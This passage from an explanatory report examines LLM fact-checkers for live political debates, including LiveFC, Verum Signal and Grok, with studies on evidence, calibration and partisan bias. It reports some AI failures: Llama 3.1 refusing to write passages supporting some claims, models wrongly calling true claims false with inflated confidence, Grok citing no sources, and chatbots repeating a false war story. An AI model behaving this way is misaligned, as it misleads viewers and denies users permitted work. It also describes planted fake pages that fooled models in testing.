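Outdated pages reduced accuracy the least, because a model can often choose the newest page. This works only if the dates are correct, and when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the outdated and correct pages, accuracy fell by another 7 points. Developers can also put the relevant date in the prompt, as *OpenFC* (2026) does, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that only some models respond to a stated date.

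Choosing the newest page doesn't help when that page is about something slightly different. This kind of mistake caused about a third of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' test. One BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots used English pages that gave 10 to 12 percent. In an example from Usmanova and colleagues, a system rejected a true claim that a vaccine had cut symptomatic COVID-19 by 90 percent because the page it found reported 70 percent for a different group in the trial. As in claim matching, the system should compare details such as place, period and population before it uses a number.

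Sources that repeat the speaker are a particular danger in politics because candidates use the same lines for months. By the time of the debate, Reyes's figure may appear in dozens of articles that all go back to his campaign. Ranking by similarity puts these pages near the top, and a majority vote like LiveFC's would count the campaign's figure many times. Tracing each figure to its origin and counting that origin once would be better. If the only origin is the candidate, the system has no independent evidence.

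Planted pages hurt the models most in Hu and colleagues' test. These pages included altered copies of the correct evidence and old stories with new dates. The models relied heavily on web addresses to decide what to trust, and swapping the addresses of real and fake pages lowered accuracy by 24 points. When addresses were visible, asking GPT-5.4-mini to screen each page for relevance and reliability before judging the claim raised its accuracy from 43 to 58 percent. Screening also helped a second model but made a third much less accurate, and it would add to the delay.

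Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, point out that fact-checking systems often trust the pages they find without question, or assume that a high search ranking makes a page credible. They suggest giving the system background checks, which are short profiles of each source's owners, funding, political leaning and record of accuracy. Developers could prepare these before a debate, so they would add little delay during it. LLMs aren't yet good at writing them. The best of eight models reproduced only about 30 percent of the facts in profiles written by people. For a state debate, though, a newsroom could write profiles of the main local outlets by hand and have the system treat unfamiliar sites with caution.

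## Turning evidence into a verdict

Systems that find the same pages can still give opposite verdicts, because they have different rules for combining what the pages say.

### Counting passages or reading them together

LiveFC judges each passage separately and goes with the majority. Other systems label a claim "supported" if a large enough share of the passages support it.

Suppose Reyes says, "Fourteen rural hospitals have closed since Governor Hale took office," and the search returns these seven passages:

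| Passage | Hospitals closed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State licensing list | 9 | Refutes |
| Governor's press release citing the list | 9 | Refutes |
| Newspaper story about the press release | 9 | Refutes |
| TV station's story about the press release | 9 | Refutes |
| Hospital association's report | 14 | Supports |
| Interview with the association's director | 14 | Supports |
| Trade magazine's summary of the report | 14 | Supports |

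Four passages refute the claim and three support it, so a majority vote gives "refuted". The supporting share is 43 percent, so a system that requires 25 percent support would label the claim "supported", and one that requires 75 percent would not.

Neither rule takes into account that the seven passages contain only two separate counts. If seven judgements were independent and each had a 75 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right 93 percent of the time, but copies of one press release add no further evidence.

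Judging passages one at a time also stops a system from combining them. One page might show that the state had 52 rural hospitals in January 2023, and another that it has 38 now. Together they suggest that fourteen have closed, which neither page shows alone.

The alternative is to give an LLM all the evidence and have it choose the verdict, as Putta and colleagues do in ClaimCheck. The system in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) also has the LLM set out the evidence behind its label and rate its own confidence. An LLM that reads all seven passages can detect that the association counted five hospitals that still have emergency rooms, and explain that the answer depends on what "closed" means. But its decision is harder to check than a vote, which anyone can recount.

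In 2024, V and Setty found that their LiveFC voting system did better than GPT-4, with a macro-F1 of 0.708 against 0.630. The test had only 38 claims, of which LiveFC got 28 right and GPT-4 got 24. LiveFC's published scores fit only one breakdown of its errors: it caught eight of the 12 false claims and disputed six of the 26 true ones, so six of its 14 "disputed" verdicts were wrong.

### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

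In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested a threshold system called RealTiCheck on recent claims. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses LLMs to assess the results, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. On benchmark datasets it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, higher than comparable earlier systems.

Limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9 percent. Limiting it to documents relevant to the claim improved the score by 14.7 percent, and applying both limits improved it by 19.1 percent. Relevance therefore seems to matter more than the type of publisher. A strict mainstream-news filter could do harm in a state debate, since it would remove the licensing list from Reyes's seven passages.

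The researchers were surprised that majority voting often did worse than a threshold. One likely reason is that many pages on the right subject don't confirm the exact detail in a claim, so a true claim can easily fall short of a majority.

They then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. The fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time, so this test is a much better guide to live performance than one on old claims. With a 75 percent threshold, RealTiCheck's precision for the "supported" label, the share of those verdicts that the fact-checkers agreed with, was 88 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, its F1 for that label was 0.83. F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.87, on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so disagreement among them probably explains only some of the system's errors.

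These headline figures all describe the "supported" label. In a debate, the more damaging mistake is to tell viewers that a true statement is unsupported, and a system can score well on "supported" while often making that mistake. Suppose RealTiCheck made the same number of errors on each label. If the fact-checkers rated half of the 174 claims as supported, an F1 of 0.83 would mean that about 83 percent of its "unsupported" verdicts were right. If they rated 130 as supported, the same F1 would mean that only half of its "unsupported" verdicts were right. Debates are probably closer to the second case, if most checkable statements in them are true.

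Raising the threshold moves errors from one label to the other. At 75 percent, the system labels few false claims "supported", but it labels more true claims "unsupported". Arya and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for routine work and a looser one for high-stakes events, when missing something matters more. For a debate, using both thresholds would be safer, with "supported" above 75 percent, "disputed" below 25 percent and no verdict in between. Reyes's claim, at 43 percent, would get no verdict.

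The label "unsupported" also covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims too new for any page to confirm. Viewers who see it next to a candidate's name will probably read it as "false".

### When true statements mislead

Even with perfect evidence, many political claims don't fit either of two labels. Suppose Hale, who took office in January 2023, says in October 2026, "Murder is down in this state." These are the invented figures:

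| Baseline year | Murders that year | Change by 2025 (330 murders) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 300 | Up 10% |
| 2021 | 440 | Down 25% |
| 2022 | 400 | Down 17.5% |

Hale's claim is true if the comparison starts in 2022, just before she took office, and false if it starts in 2019. Reyes could also correctly say "Murder is up", measuring from 2019. If claim normalisation adds "since Hale took office" to her claim, the system will support it, and if it adds "since 2019", the system will dispute it. This rewriting step therefore determines the verdict before the search begins, and a label alone wouldn't show viewers which starting year the system used.

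Suppose Hale says, "My policing plan cut murders by 17.5 percent." The figure is right, so pages that repeat it will seem to support her claim, but they may contain no evidence that her plan was the cause. Murders may have fallen just as much in neighbouring states. Some causal claims can still be checked. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a congresswoman's statement that the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each", which PolitiFact rated "True". A system can check a claim like this if it finds a study that estimated the effect, rather than one that only reports what happened afterwards.

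When a claim uses a vague quantity, the fact-checker has to decide where the cut-off is. In a 2016 debate, Mike Pence said that under the Obama administration "we've almost doubled the national debt". Reasonable people could disagree about whether an increase of 70 or 80 percent is close enough. Other claims are exact but leave something out. Hale might truthfully say that the rural clinic fund is the largest in the state's history, even though inflation means it pays for less care than it did ten years ago.

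PolitiFact handles such cases with intermediate ratings. "Half True" means a statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details. LLMs have not made these distinctions reliably. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 rated nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims correctly when the only options were true and false. With all six ratings, its accuracy ranged from 10 to 47 percent, depending on the rating.

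Researchers often avoid this difficulty by merging the six ratings into two, but the results depend on where they divide the scale. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) tested OpenAI models on 1,165 PolitiFact claims. When they counted "Half True" as acceptable, as is usual, their best version of GPT-4o reached an F1 of 79 percent. But every model matched PolitiFact most closely when "Half True" counted as misinformation. A live system that uses a similar model may therefore dispute many statements that PolitiFact would call half true.

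People also find the middle category hard. In *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two people sorted 100 of Grok's answers to users on X into true, false, mixed and declined, based on what Grok had concluded. They agreed on 84 percent of all the answers, but on 99 percent of those that both had labelled either true or false. Identifying Grok's conclusion should be easier than judging a politician's claim.

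A short statement of the facts would often be more useful than any label. "Murders: down 17.5% since 2022, up 10% since 2019" fits on a screen and lets viewers see why both candidates think they are right.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers differ widely in which claims they check, outside debates too. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.5 percent of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. Some of this difference is because Snopes also covers many internet rumours.

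Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims they suspect are false. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) notes that FactCheck.org does this and doesn't list the claims it finds enough evidence for. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's reached a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". A system tested on these archives can score well even if it labels a large share of true claims false, because the archives contain few true claims.

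Some current models tend to call true claims false. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked seven commercial LLMs for one-word verdicts on 800 PolitiFact claims, without letting them search. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called between 68 and 70 percent of the true claims false. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with an average accuracy of 79 percent across true and false claims. The models had no evidence and could not abstain, so a system with search should do considerably better. But when a search finds nothing useful, a model with this tendency is likely to dispute the claim.

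Agreement on ratings can also be low. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied fact-checking requests on X and hired three professionals to rate 188 of the posts. According to Wack and Warren, the professionals agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time, and Grok agreed with them almost as often.

Disagreement of this size limits the score that even a perfect system could get. If two fact-checkers each choose the right one of two labels with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then:

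agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two fact-checkers are each right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent of claims, and a perfect system would match either of them on 90 percent. Agreement of 59.3 percent implies that each fact-checker is right about 72 percent of the time. With more than two labels, that figure could be slightly higher, but no more than 77 percent. A perfect system would therefore appear wrong on about a quarter of these posts. If fact-checkers sometimes make the same mistake, its measured accuracy would be even lower.

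Posts on X are probably harder to rate than the claims that fact-checkers choose to write about, because many are fragments or jokes. Fact-checkers also spend longer on a published article. Agreement is better on AVeriTeC, a dataset of published claims, but the kappa of 0.619 between its labellers is still far from perfect (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023).

Small differences between systems therefore mean very little. If one system matches PolitiFact on 84 percent of claims and another on 81 percent, the first may just be better at imitating PolitiFact's habits, such as how strict it is about "almost doubled". Researchers could make their figures much easier to interpret by having at least two fact-checkers rate every claim independently, then publishing how often they agreed next to the system's score. They could also report results separately for claims on which the fact-checkers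 were unanimous, as Arya and colleagues did, because disagreement among the fact-checkers can't explain a system's errors on those claims.

### Do the verdicts favour one party?

In the first presidential debate of 2024, LiveFC disputed 205 of Donald Trump's 352 claims (58 percent) and 170 of Joe Biden's 339 (50 percent). This could mean that Trump said more false things, that LiveFC made more mistakes on his true statements, or both. The totals aren't enough to tell which. In an invented example that shows why, each candidate makes 100 claims.

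| | False claims made | False claims disputed | True claims disputed | Total disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: Hale | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| System A: Reyes | 40 | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| System B: Hale | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| System B: Reyes | 20 | 16 | 22 | 38 |

System A treats the candidates equally, catching 80 percent of each one's false claims and wrongly disputing 10 percent of their true claims. It disputes more of Reyes's claims because he made more false ones. In the System B case, the candidates are equally honest, but the system wrongly disputes 28 percent of Reyes's true claims. Viewers see the same totals in both cases.

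The same problem affects evidence from X, where Renault and colleagues found that AI assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. The lower ratings could reflect what people posted, how the assistants judged it, or which posts users asked about.

Researchers can isolate the effect of party by keeping the claim the same and changing only the label on the speaker. AlDahoul and Zaki did this with 552 politically neutral claims, labeling each poster a "Proud Democrat" or a "Proud Republican". They compared several open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training shifted Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B toward answering "false" for Republicans relative to Democrats, and shifted OLMo-2 32B the other way. Even the largest shift was small, equivalent to less than three percentage points in the probability of answering "false".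 The effects may be larger for claims about abortion or immigration, which the researchers excluded to separate the effect of the party label from that of the claim's content.

An earlier test in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used true and false statements by Democratic and Republican politicians. GPT-4 and Gemini became slightly more accurate when they were given the speaker's identity, but adding the speaker's party didn't clearly help. Information about the speaker can also bias a model. All seven commercial models in AlDahoul and Zaki's study were more suspicious of a claim if two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. If a live system includes a candidate's past ratings in its prompt, old verdicts could therefore influence new ones.

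Bias can also enter before the verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a system in which Llama 3.1 writes passages for and against a claim to help find evidence. The model refused to write passages supporting some claims about Trump, and the researchers worried that such refusals would bias the system against controversial claims. But in their tests, the final verdicts stayed stable even when the system retrieved quite different documents.

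DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited highly reliable sources that leaned left, with lean judged by which party's supporters shared them on Twitter. This was still true when they excluded PolitiFact's own pages. The lean could affect which claims get a confident verdict, and it will affect whether Republican viewers trust the result. Citing left-leaning sources doesn't make a verdict wrong, however, and the reliable sources on a topic may lean left.

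None of this shows that LLM fact-checkers in general make more errors against one party. Models differ enough that a general answer is unlikely, so developers would have to test each system. They could run every claim from a past debate twice, swapping the candidates' parties the second time, and count how many verdicts change. They should also publish the share of each party's true claims that the system disputes. This second test depends on fair reference verdicts, since those determine which claims count as true. If the fact-checkers who wrote them share the system's bias, the test won't detect it.

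### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a confidence score to each verdict. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80 percent of the verdicts with 80 percent confidence are correct. A common way to measure this is to sort verdicts into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

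Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 verdicts with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 right (80 percent), then gives 40 verdicts with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right (60 percent). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, all of it from overconfidence in the first group.

The scores come from several places, and none is automatically a probability of being right. The supporting share of 43 percent for Reyes's claim describes the search results, and would change if one more newspaper covered the press release. Researchers can also read the probabilities that an LLM gives to "True" and "False" as its next word. AlDahoul and Zaki could do this with only one of their seven commercial models. The other six don't provide those probabilities, so the researchers had to ask each model for a number from 0 to 100.

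Numbers that LLMs give in this way can be far off. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* tested GPT-5.4 mini on PolitiFact claims. The model gave false and mostly false claims an average misleadingness score of 0.91 out of 1, but it gave true and mostly true claims 0.73. The researchers had to set the cut-off at 0.86 to separate the two groups, and the model still flagged 48 percent of the true and mostly true claims.

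Confidence that is accurate on one set of claims can also be badly wrong on another. About 91 percent of the claims in that test were false or mostly false, so when GPT-5.4 mini flagged a claim, it was right 95 percent of the time. In a debate where only a fifth of the claims were false, its flags would be right about a third of the time. A developer who measured confidence on PolitiFact's archive and displayed "95% confident" during a debate would seriously mislead viewers. Calibration has to use claims from earlier debates, including plenty of true ones.

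Models also differ greatly in how often they give no verdict. When given no evidence, Llama 3.1 chose "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, whereas in an earlier study ChatGPT gave no verdict on only 1 to 8 percent. Changing the model in a live system could change how many verdicts appear on screen, even if the settings stay the same.

Running a claim several times also helps gauge confidence. When AlDahoul and Zaki submitted their prompts to the Claude models twice, 3 to 4 percent of the verdicts changed. A system should treat a verdict that changes between identical runs as too uncertain to show. Consistency is only weak evidence that a verdict is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Some uncertainty comes from the claims themselves. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* reports that the system's errors often coincided with ambiguous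 fact-checks or noisy data, so a confidence score should also be low for claims that would divide human fact-checkers.

### When the source doesn't back the verdict

Viewers can check a verdict only if the system tells them where it came from. Wack and Warren had an LLM classify 30,390 of Grok's answers to users who asked whether a post was true. Only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent gave no evidence.

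A link can be worse than no link if the page doesn't support the system's verdict. Suppose a system labels Reyes's claim "supported" and links to the state licensing list, which shows nine closures. Few people will open the list and count during a debate, so the link mostly makes the verdict look more trustworthy. A page can also support the verdict but be unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four chat assistants for both problems, using 100 claims on topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

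LiveFC shows its evidence and a summary with each verdict. V and Setty asked three people with a background in automated fact-checking to rate the evidence for 20 claims from the 2024 debate. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it middling average scores of 3.5 for completeness and 3.6 for usefulness. Viewers without that background would probably find it harder to notice what was missing.

The verdict may not be based on the evidence on screen, so the summary may not explain the verdict even if it appears to. If a model's verdict stays the same when its documents change, as often happened in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, the model may be relying on what it learned in training.

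Developers can catch some of these errors automatically. If the system has to quote the sentence it relies on, ordinary code can confirm that the sentence appears on the cited page. A second model can then judge the claim from the quotation alone. If it doesn't reach the same verdict as the first model, the system should withhold the verdict. This would catch the licensing list showing nine closures, but not a hospital association report that defines "closed" in a way most viewers wouldn't expect.

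## How complete systems have performed on debates and on X

LiveFC, Verum Signal and Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X, are among the few complete systems with a public record on real political claims.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a system transcribes 95 percent of check-worthy claims correctly, names the right speaker for 95 percent, selects 90 percent for checking, finds good evidence for 85 percent and draws the right conclusion for 85 percent. If the errors are independent, the share of claims that get through all five stages is:

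0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59

About four claims in ten would go wrong at some stage. Of every 100 claims, the system would fail to select ten, so those would get no verdict. Of the other 90, about 59 (65 percent) would get a verdict reached without a mistake.

The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how often the errors fall on the same claims. If all the errors fall on the same 15 claims in every 100, the other 85 are processed without an error. If no claim has more than one error, only 50 are, because the five error rates add up to 50 percent.

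The system can also make a mistake and still show the right label. If Reyes says fourteen hospitals have closed, the system transcribes this as "forty", and the true number is nine, "disputed" is the right label for both numbers. If half of the verdicts affected by a mistake were right by luck, about 83 percent of the labels on screen would be right, but the explanations beside many of them would still be wrong.

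However, the calculation overestimates accuracy when the component scores come from clean tests. A verdict model that is right 85 percent of the time on well-written claims with relevant evidence will do worse on garbled claims with the wrong documents. The calculation also leaves out sentences the system should not have selected, each of which can put a pointless verdict on screen. Measuring the effect of these problems requires testing the whole system on a real event.

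### LiveFC and the 30 claims

V and Setty ran such a test on the first presidential debate of 2024. LiveFC's 691 claims included all 30 that PolitiFact had checked. On those 30, LiveFC's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 83.92 out of 100 when measured against PolitiFact's, with average precision of 82.59 and recall of 85.78. Weighting each label by how often it occurred raised F1 to 87.26.

That is a good result, and better than the macro-F1 of 0.708 that LiveFC's verdict component scored on 38 claims in the offline test. LiveFC doesn't seem to have copied PolitiFact, since V and Setty say they filter out evidence from fact-checking sites. But LiveFC also searches an index of published fact-checks, and they don't explain how the filter works with that index. Both candidates had been repeating many of their claims for months, so older articles probably contained some of the answers.

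Judging by the scores, LiveFC got about 26 of the 30 claims right, or 87 percent. With so few claims, luck has a large effect, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from roughly 70 to 95 percent. A system with a true accuracy of 70 percent would get at least 26 right about 3 percent of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 95 percent would get 26 or fewer right about 6 percent of the time.

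Finding all 30 claims is less impressive given that LiveFC selected 691 in a 90-minute debate. That is about one every eight seconds, which is too many for a viewer to read. V and Setty later removed some selections as false positives, but they don't say how many or whether the 691 includes them. Anyone following the system live would have seen those false positives.

The other 661 verdicts remain untested because PolitiFact didn't rate those claims. The 30 it did rate aren't representative of the rest, since its journalists chose claims that seemed important and open to dispute. Prominent claims tend to have plenty of coverage for a search to find. The remaining claims probably include easy ones about the candidates' careers and obscure ones with little evidence, so accuracy on them could be better or worse. If the accuracy range of 70 to 95 percent applied to them, between 33 and 198 of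 the 661 verdicts would be wrong.

Two fact-checkers could estimate LiveFC's accuracy by rating a random sample of 200 of the 661 claims, using only evidence from before the debate ended. If LiveFC got 85 percent of the sample right, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

### Why the disputed totals are not rates of lying

LiveFC disputed 205 of Trump's 352 claims and 170 of Biden's 339. These totals can't show how often either man lied, because a lie requires an intent to deceive. As with the invented systems A and B, they don't show how often he was wrong either. If *s* is the share of a candidate's selected claims that were false, then:

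disputed share = *s* × (share of false claims disputed) + (1 − *s*) × (share of true claims disputed)

The answer depends heavily on LiveFC's error rates in the debate, which nobody has measured. The table shows the equation's solution for three possible sets of error rates, assuming the rates were the same for both candidates.

| LiveFC's error rates | Trump's false claims | Biden's false claims |
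|---|---|---|
| No errors | 58% | 50% |
| As in the offline test: disputes 67% of false claims and 23% of true ones | 81% | 62% |
| Invented: disputes 90% of false claims and 40% of true ones | 36% | 20% |

The second row is hard to believe because even unreliable politicians fill much of a debate with roughly true statements. LiveFC therefore probably disputed true statements more often in the debate than in the offline test. Trump has the higher share in every row, but only because of the assumption that LiveFC treated the candidates alike.

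LiveFC's trial with the Danish fact-checkers at Tjekdet tested it in a safer role, with journalists reviewing its output. Its developers, V and Setty, report that it helped the fact-checkers catch important claims they would otherwise have missed, but give no numbers. It would be more useful to know how many of LiveFC's suggestions the staff used or rejected, and how long it took to sort them.

### Verum Signal's autumn season

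Verum Signal is much more selective than LiveFC. It covered 22 debates in full and three in part. In the debates it covered in full, it rated between 25 and 80 claims each, with an average of 54. A viewer could plausibly follow that many verdicts over an evening, but LiveFC produced almost 13 times as many in one debate. Differences between the candidates can't explain a gap that large, so the two systems must use very different criteria for what is worth checking.

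Software can cover more debates in one evening than most newsrooms could staff. On October 8, Verum Signal rated 226 claims from four debates, three for the Senate in Georgia, Maine and Michigan and one for governor in Maine.

Verum Signal changed 43 of its 1,212 ratings, or 3.5 percent, after review. The company reviewed only flagged ratings, so this figure leaves out any errors that nobody flagged.

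Suppose the company reviewed 120 flagged ratings, changed 43 of them, and did not recheck the other 1,092. If 2 percent of those 1,092 were wrong, the true error rate across all the ratings would be about 5 percent. If 15 percent were wrong, it would be about 17 percent. Both rates are consistent with the published figures. A more thorough review would also change more ratings, so a low number of changes could mean that the system is accurate or that the review was light.

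Forty-eight claims have correction notes, slightly more than the number of changed ratings, so the extra notes must be about something else. Some may concern who made the claim, since Verum Signal rechecks the speakers' names after every debate.

These figures all come from the company itself, but it has published enough for outsiders to test its ratings. Each claim appears with its speaker, its rating and, on average, about three sources. Fact-checkers could rate a random sample without seeing Verum Signal's answers and then compare the ratings. The company also doesn't score candidates or parties, which avoids the problem with LiveFC's totals.

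### A possible comparison in Maine

According to *Media Monitor*, the automated system Verum Signal covered the second debate between Senator Susan Collins and Troy Jackson on October 8, as did PolitiFact, working with the local station WMTW. The Bangor Daily News published its own check late the next afternoon (Kail and Shepherd, 2026, *Fact-checking the 2nd debate between Susan Collins and Troy Jackson*). Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their verdicts, so how often they agree is unknown.

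Comparing a system's ratings with journalists' for one debate wouldn't show much about its reliability, because journalists check so few claims. The newspaper checked six claims from the candidates' first debate, on October 6, in *Fact-checking 6 claims that dominated the Susan Collins-Troy Jackson debate* (Kail and Shepherd, 2026), while Verum Signal rated 59. Even if those 59 included all six of the newspaper's claims, the comparison would cover only a tenth of Verum Signal's ratings. A system that agreed with journalists 60 percent of the time would still match them on all six claims about one time in twenty.

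Researchers would therefore need to pool many debates and decide in advance how labels such as Verum Signal's "Overstated" correspond to PolitiFact's ratings. If they matched the labels after seeing the results, they could easily produce whatever agreement rate they wanted.

### Grok as a near-live fact-checker

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users tag it under a post on X, often to ask whether the post is true. Because the user picks the post and the claim is usually already in writing, Grok can skip transcription, speaker labels and claim selection. Its record therefore mostly reflects how well it searches for evidence and reaches a verdict.

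Grok replies at about the speed of a live system. Wack and Warren found a median reply time of 59 seconds in January and February 2026, with half of the replies taking between 45 and 75 seconds. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found a slower median of 2.68 minutes. But the median request to verify something came about six hours after the original post, by which time other people had often written about the claim, an advantage that a debate system doesn't have.

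Demand for automated fact-checking on X is high. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues put verification at 17.8 percent of Grok requests, but they included all languages and had an LLM judge the purpose of each request, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

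### How often Grok agrees with professionals

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The result changed noticeably between two versions of their paper, and Wack and Warren report the figures from the later version.

The last two columns of the table estimate how often each was right, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for pairs of fact-checkers. If a professional is right with probability *p* and Grok with probability *g*, then:

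agreement between them = *gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)

| Version | Posts | Professionals agree with each other | Grok agrees with professionals | Implied accuracy of a professional | Implied accuracy of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 64.0% | 54.5% | 76% | 59% |
| Later | 188 | 59.3% | 57.9% | 72% | 68% |

Grok was clearly worse than the professionals in the earlier version and nearly level with them in the later one. The margin of error on 188 posts, about seven percentage points, is too wide to tell from the later figures which was better. The two rows may also describe different versions of Grok. Wack and Warren attribute the later figure to Grok-3, and the earlier paper found that Grok models did better when the researchers used them directly than when the bot replied on X.

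Matching the professionals was also a low standard, because they often disagreed with each other. These posts date from 2025, though, and newer models with search have done much better on questions about the day's news.

In the earlier paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

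Wack and Warren found more agreement in 2026. They gave a Perplexity model 600 of Grok's cases and asked whether the main claim in each was accurate. When the model reached a conclusion, it matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Agreement was higher partly because these figures leave out the cases that Grok had called mixed. Perplexity rated the main claim accurate in 60 percent of the mixed cases it could resolve.

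Grok called 40 percent of 24,439 posts true, 38 percent false and 20 percent mixed, and declined to judge only 2 percent. Declining so rarely would be worrying in a debate, where many claims have no independent evidence yet. Fewer than a third of its answers named or linked to a source, so users couldn't easily check most of them.

### Breaking news

Two bots can also agree because both have made the same mistake. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both told users it was true. Six days after the first such claim appeared online, NewsGuard also asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated the story as fact. Checking one system's answer against another's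 adds little if both use the same unreliable articles.

DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, analysed about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found that Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting answers during that conflict. Such inconsistency would be especially awkward in a debate, because two candidates often repeat the same disputed figure.

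More recent accounts are mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, in the year to August 2026. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material from the 2026 war in the Middle East. In other cases, it answered correctly and cited Factnameh or other professional fact-checkers, relying on work journalists had already done, much as Squash did. Replies that mention a fact-checker aren't a fair sample of all Grok's replies, so they can't be used to estimate its overall error rate.

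In 2026, Full Fact made such copying harder by putting claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing its own fact-checks of those claims. The chatbots made several errors, especially about breaking news. Google responded that Gemini's website consistently debunked the claims when Google tried them later. Both accounts could be right, because Full Fact had used the models through a developer service, and more evidence may have been online by the time Google ran its test.

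These reports mostly document failures, so they can't show how often Grok is wrong during a crisis. They suggest that its agreement with professional fact-checkers on ordinary posts doesn't reliably predict how well it performs in the first few hours of a story. Live debates resemble those first hours when a candidate mentions something new.

### Who sees Grok's answers

Most of Grok's answers reach very few people. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80 percent of requests were replies in existing threads, where casual readers are unlikely to see them. In the sample, 77 percent of the users who tagged Grok did so only once.

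This limits both the harm from a typical wrong answer and the benefit from a right one, because the person who asked sees the answer but most people who saw the original post don't. A verdict shown on a debate broadcast would reach a large share of the audience at once, so Grok's error rate would do more damage there. Speed and accuracy figures from X are of little use for estimating that risk.

### Grok and Community Notes

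X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which users volunteer to write short notes on posts and rate each other's notes. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree in their ratings all find it helpful, a check that Grok's answers don't go through.

The drawback is that few posts get a public note. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6 percent of them, but only 3.3 percent displayed one. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

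The comparison is slightly unfair to Community Notes, because its rules don't allow it to display a note that confirms a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. About half of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true", which Community Notes could not have matched. But even among the posts that Grok judged false, only 7 percent displayed a note.

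Popular posts were somewhat more likely to have a displayed note. Posts with one made up 3.3 percent of the sample and received 5.3 percent of its likes, which is still a small share.

Notes also arrive late. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Bobek and colleagues found that the median helpful note took 21 hours from the time of the post. Most of the delay occurs while volunteers rate the notes. In Wack and Warren's data, the median first note was written only half an hour after the first Grok request, and nearly half of first notes were written before it.

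Of the posts that Grok judged true, 1.6 percent displayed a note calling them misleading. Wack and Warren found that 37 percent of those notes objected to framing, missing context or a minor detail rather than the main claim. In such cases Grok and the note could both be right. True but misleading statements cause the same difficulty in debates.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that projected participation if Grok had never launched. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in proposed notes but say they can't show from their data that Grok caused it.

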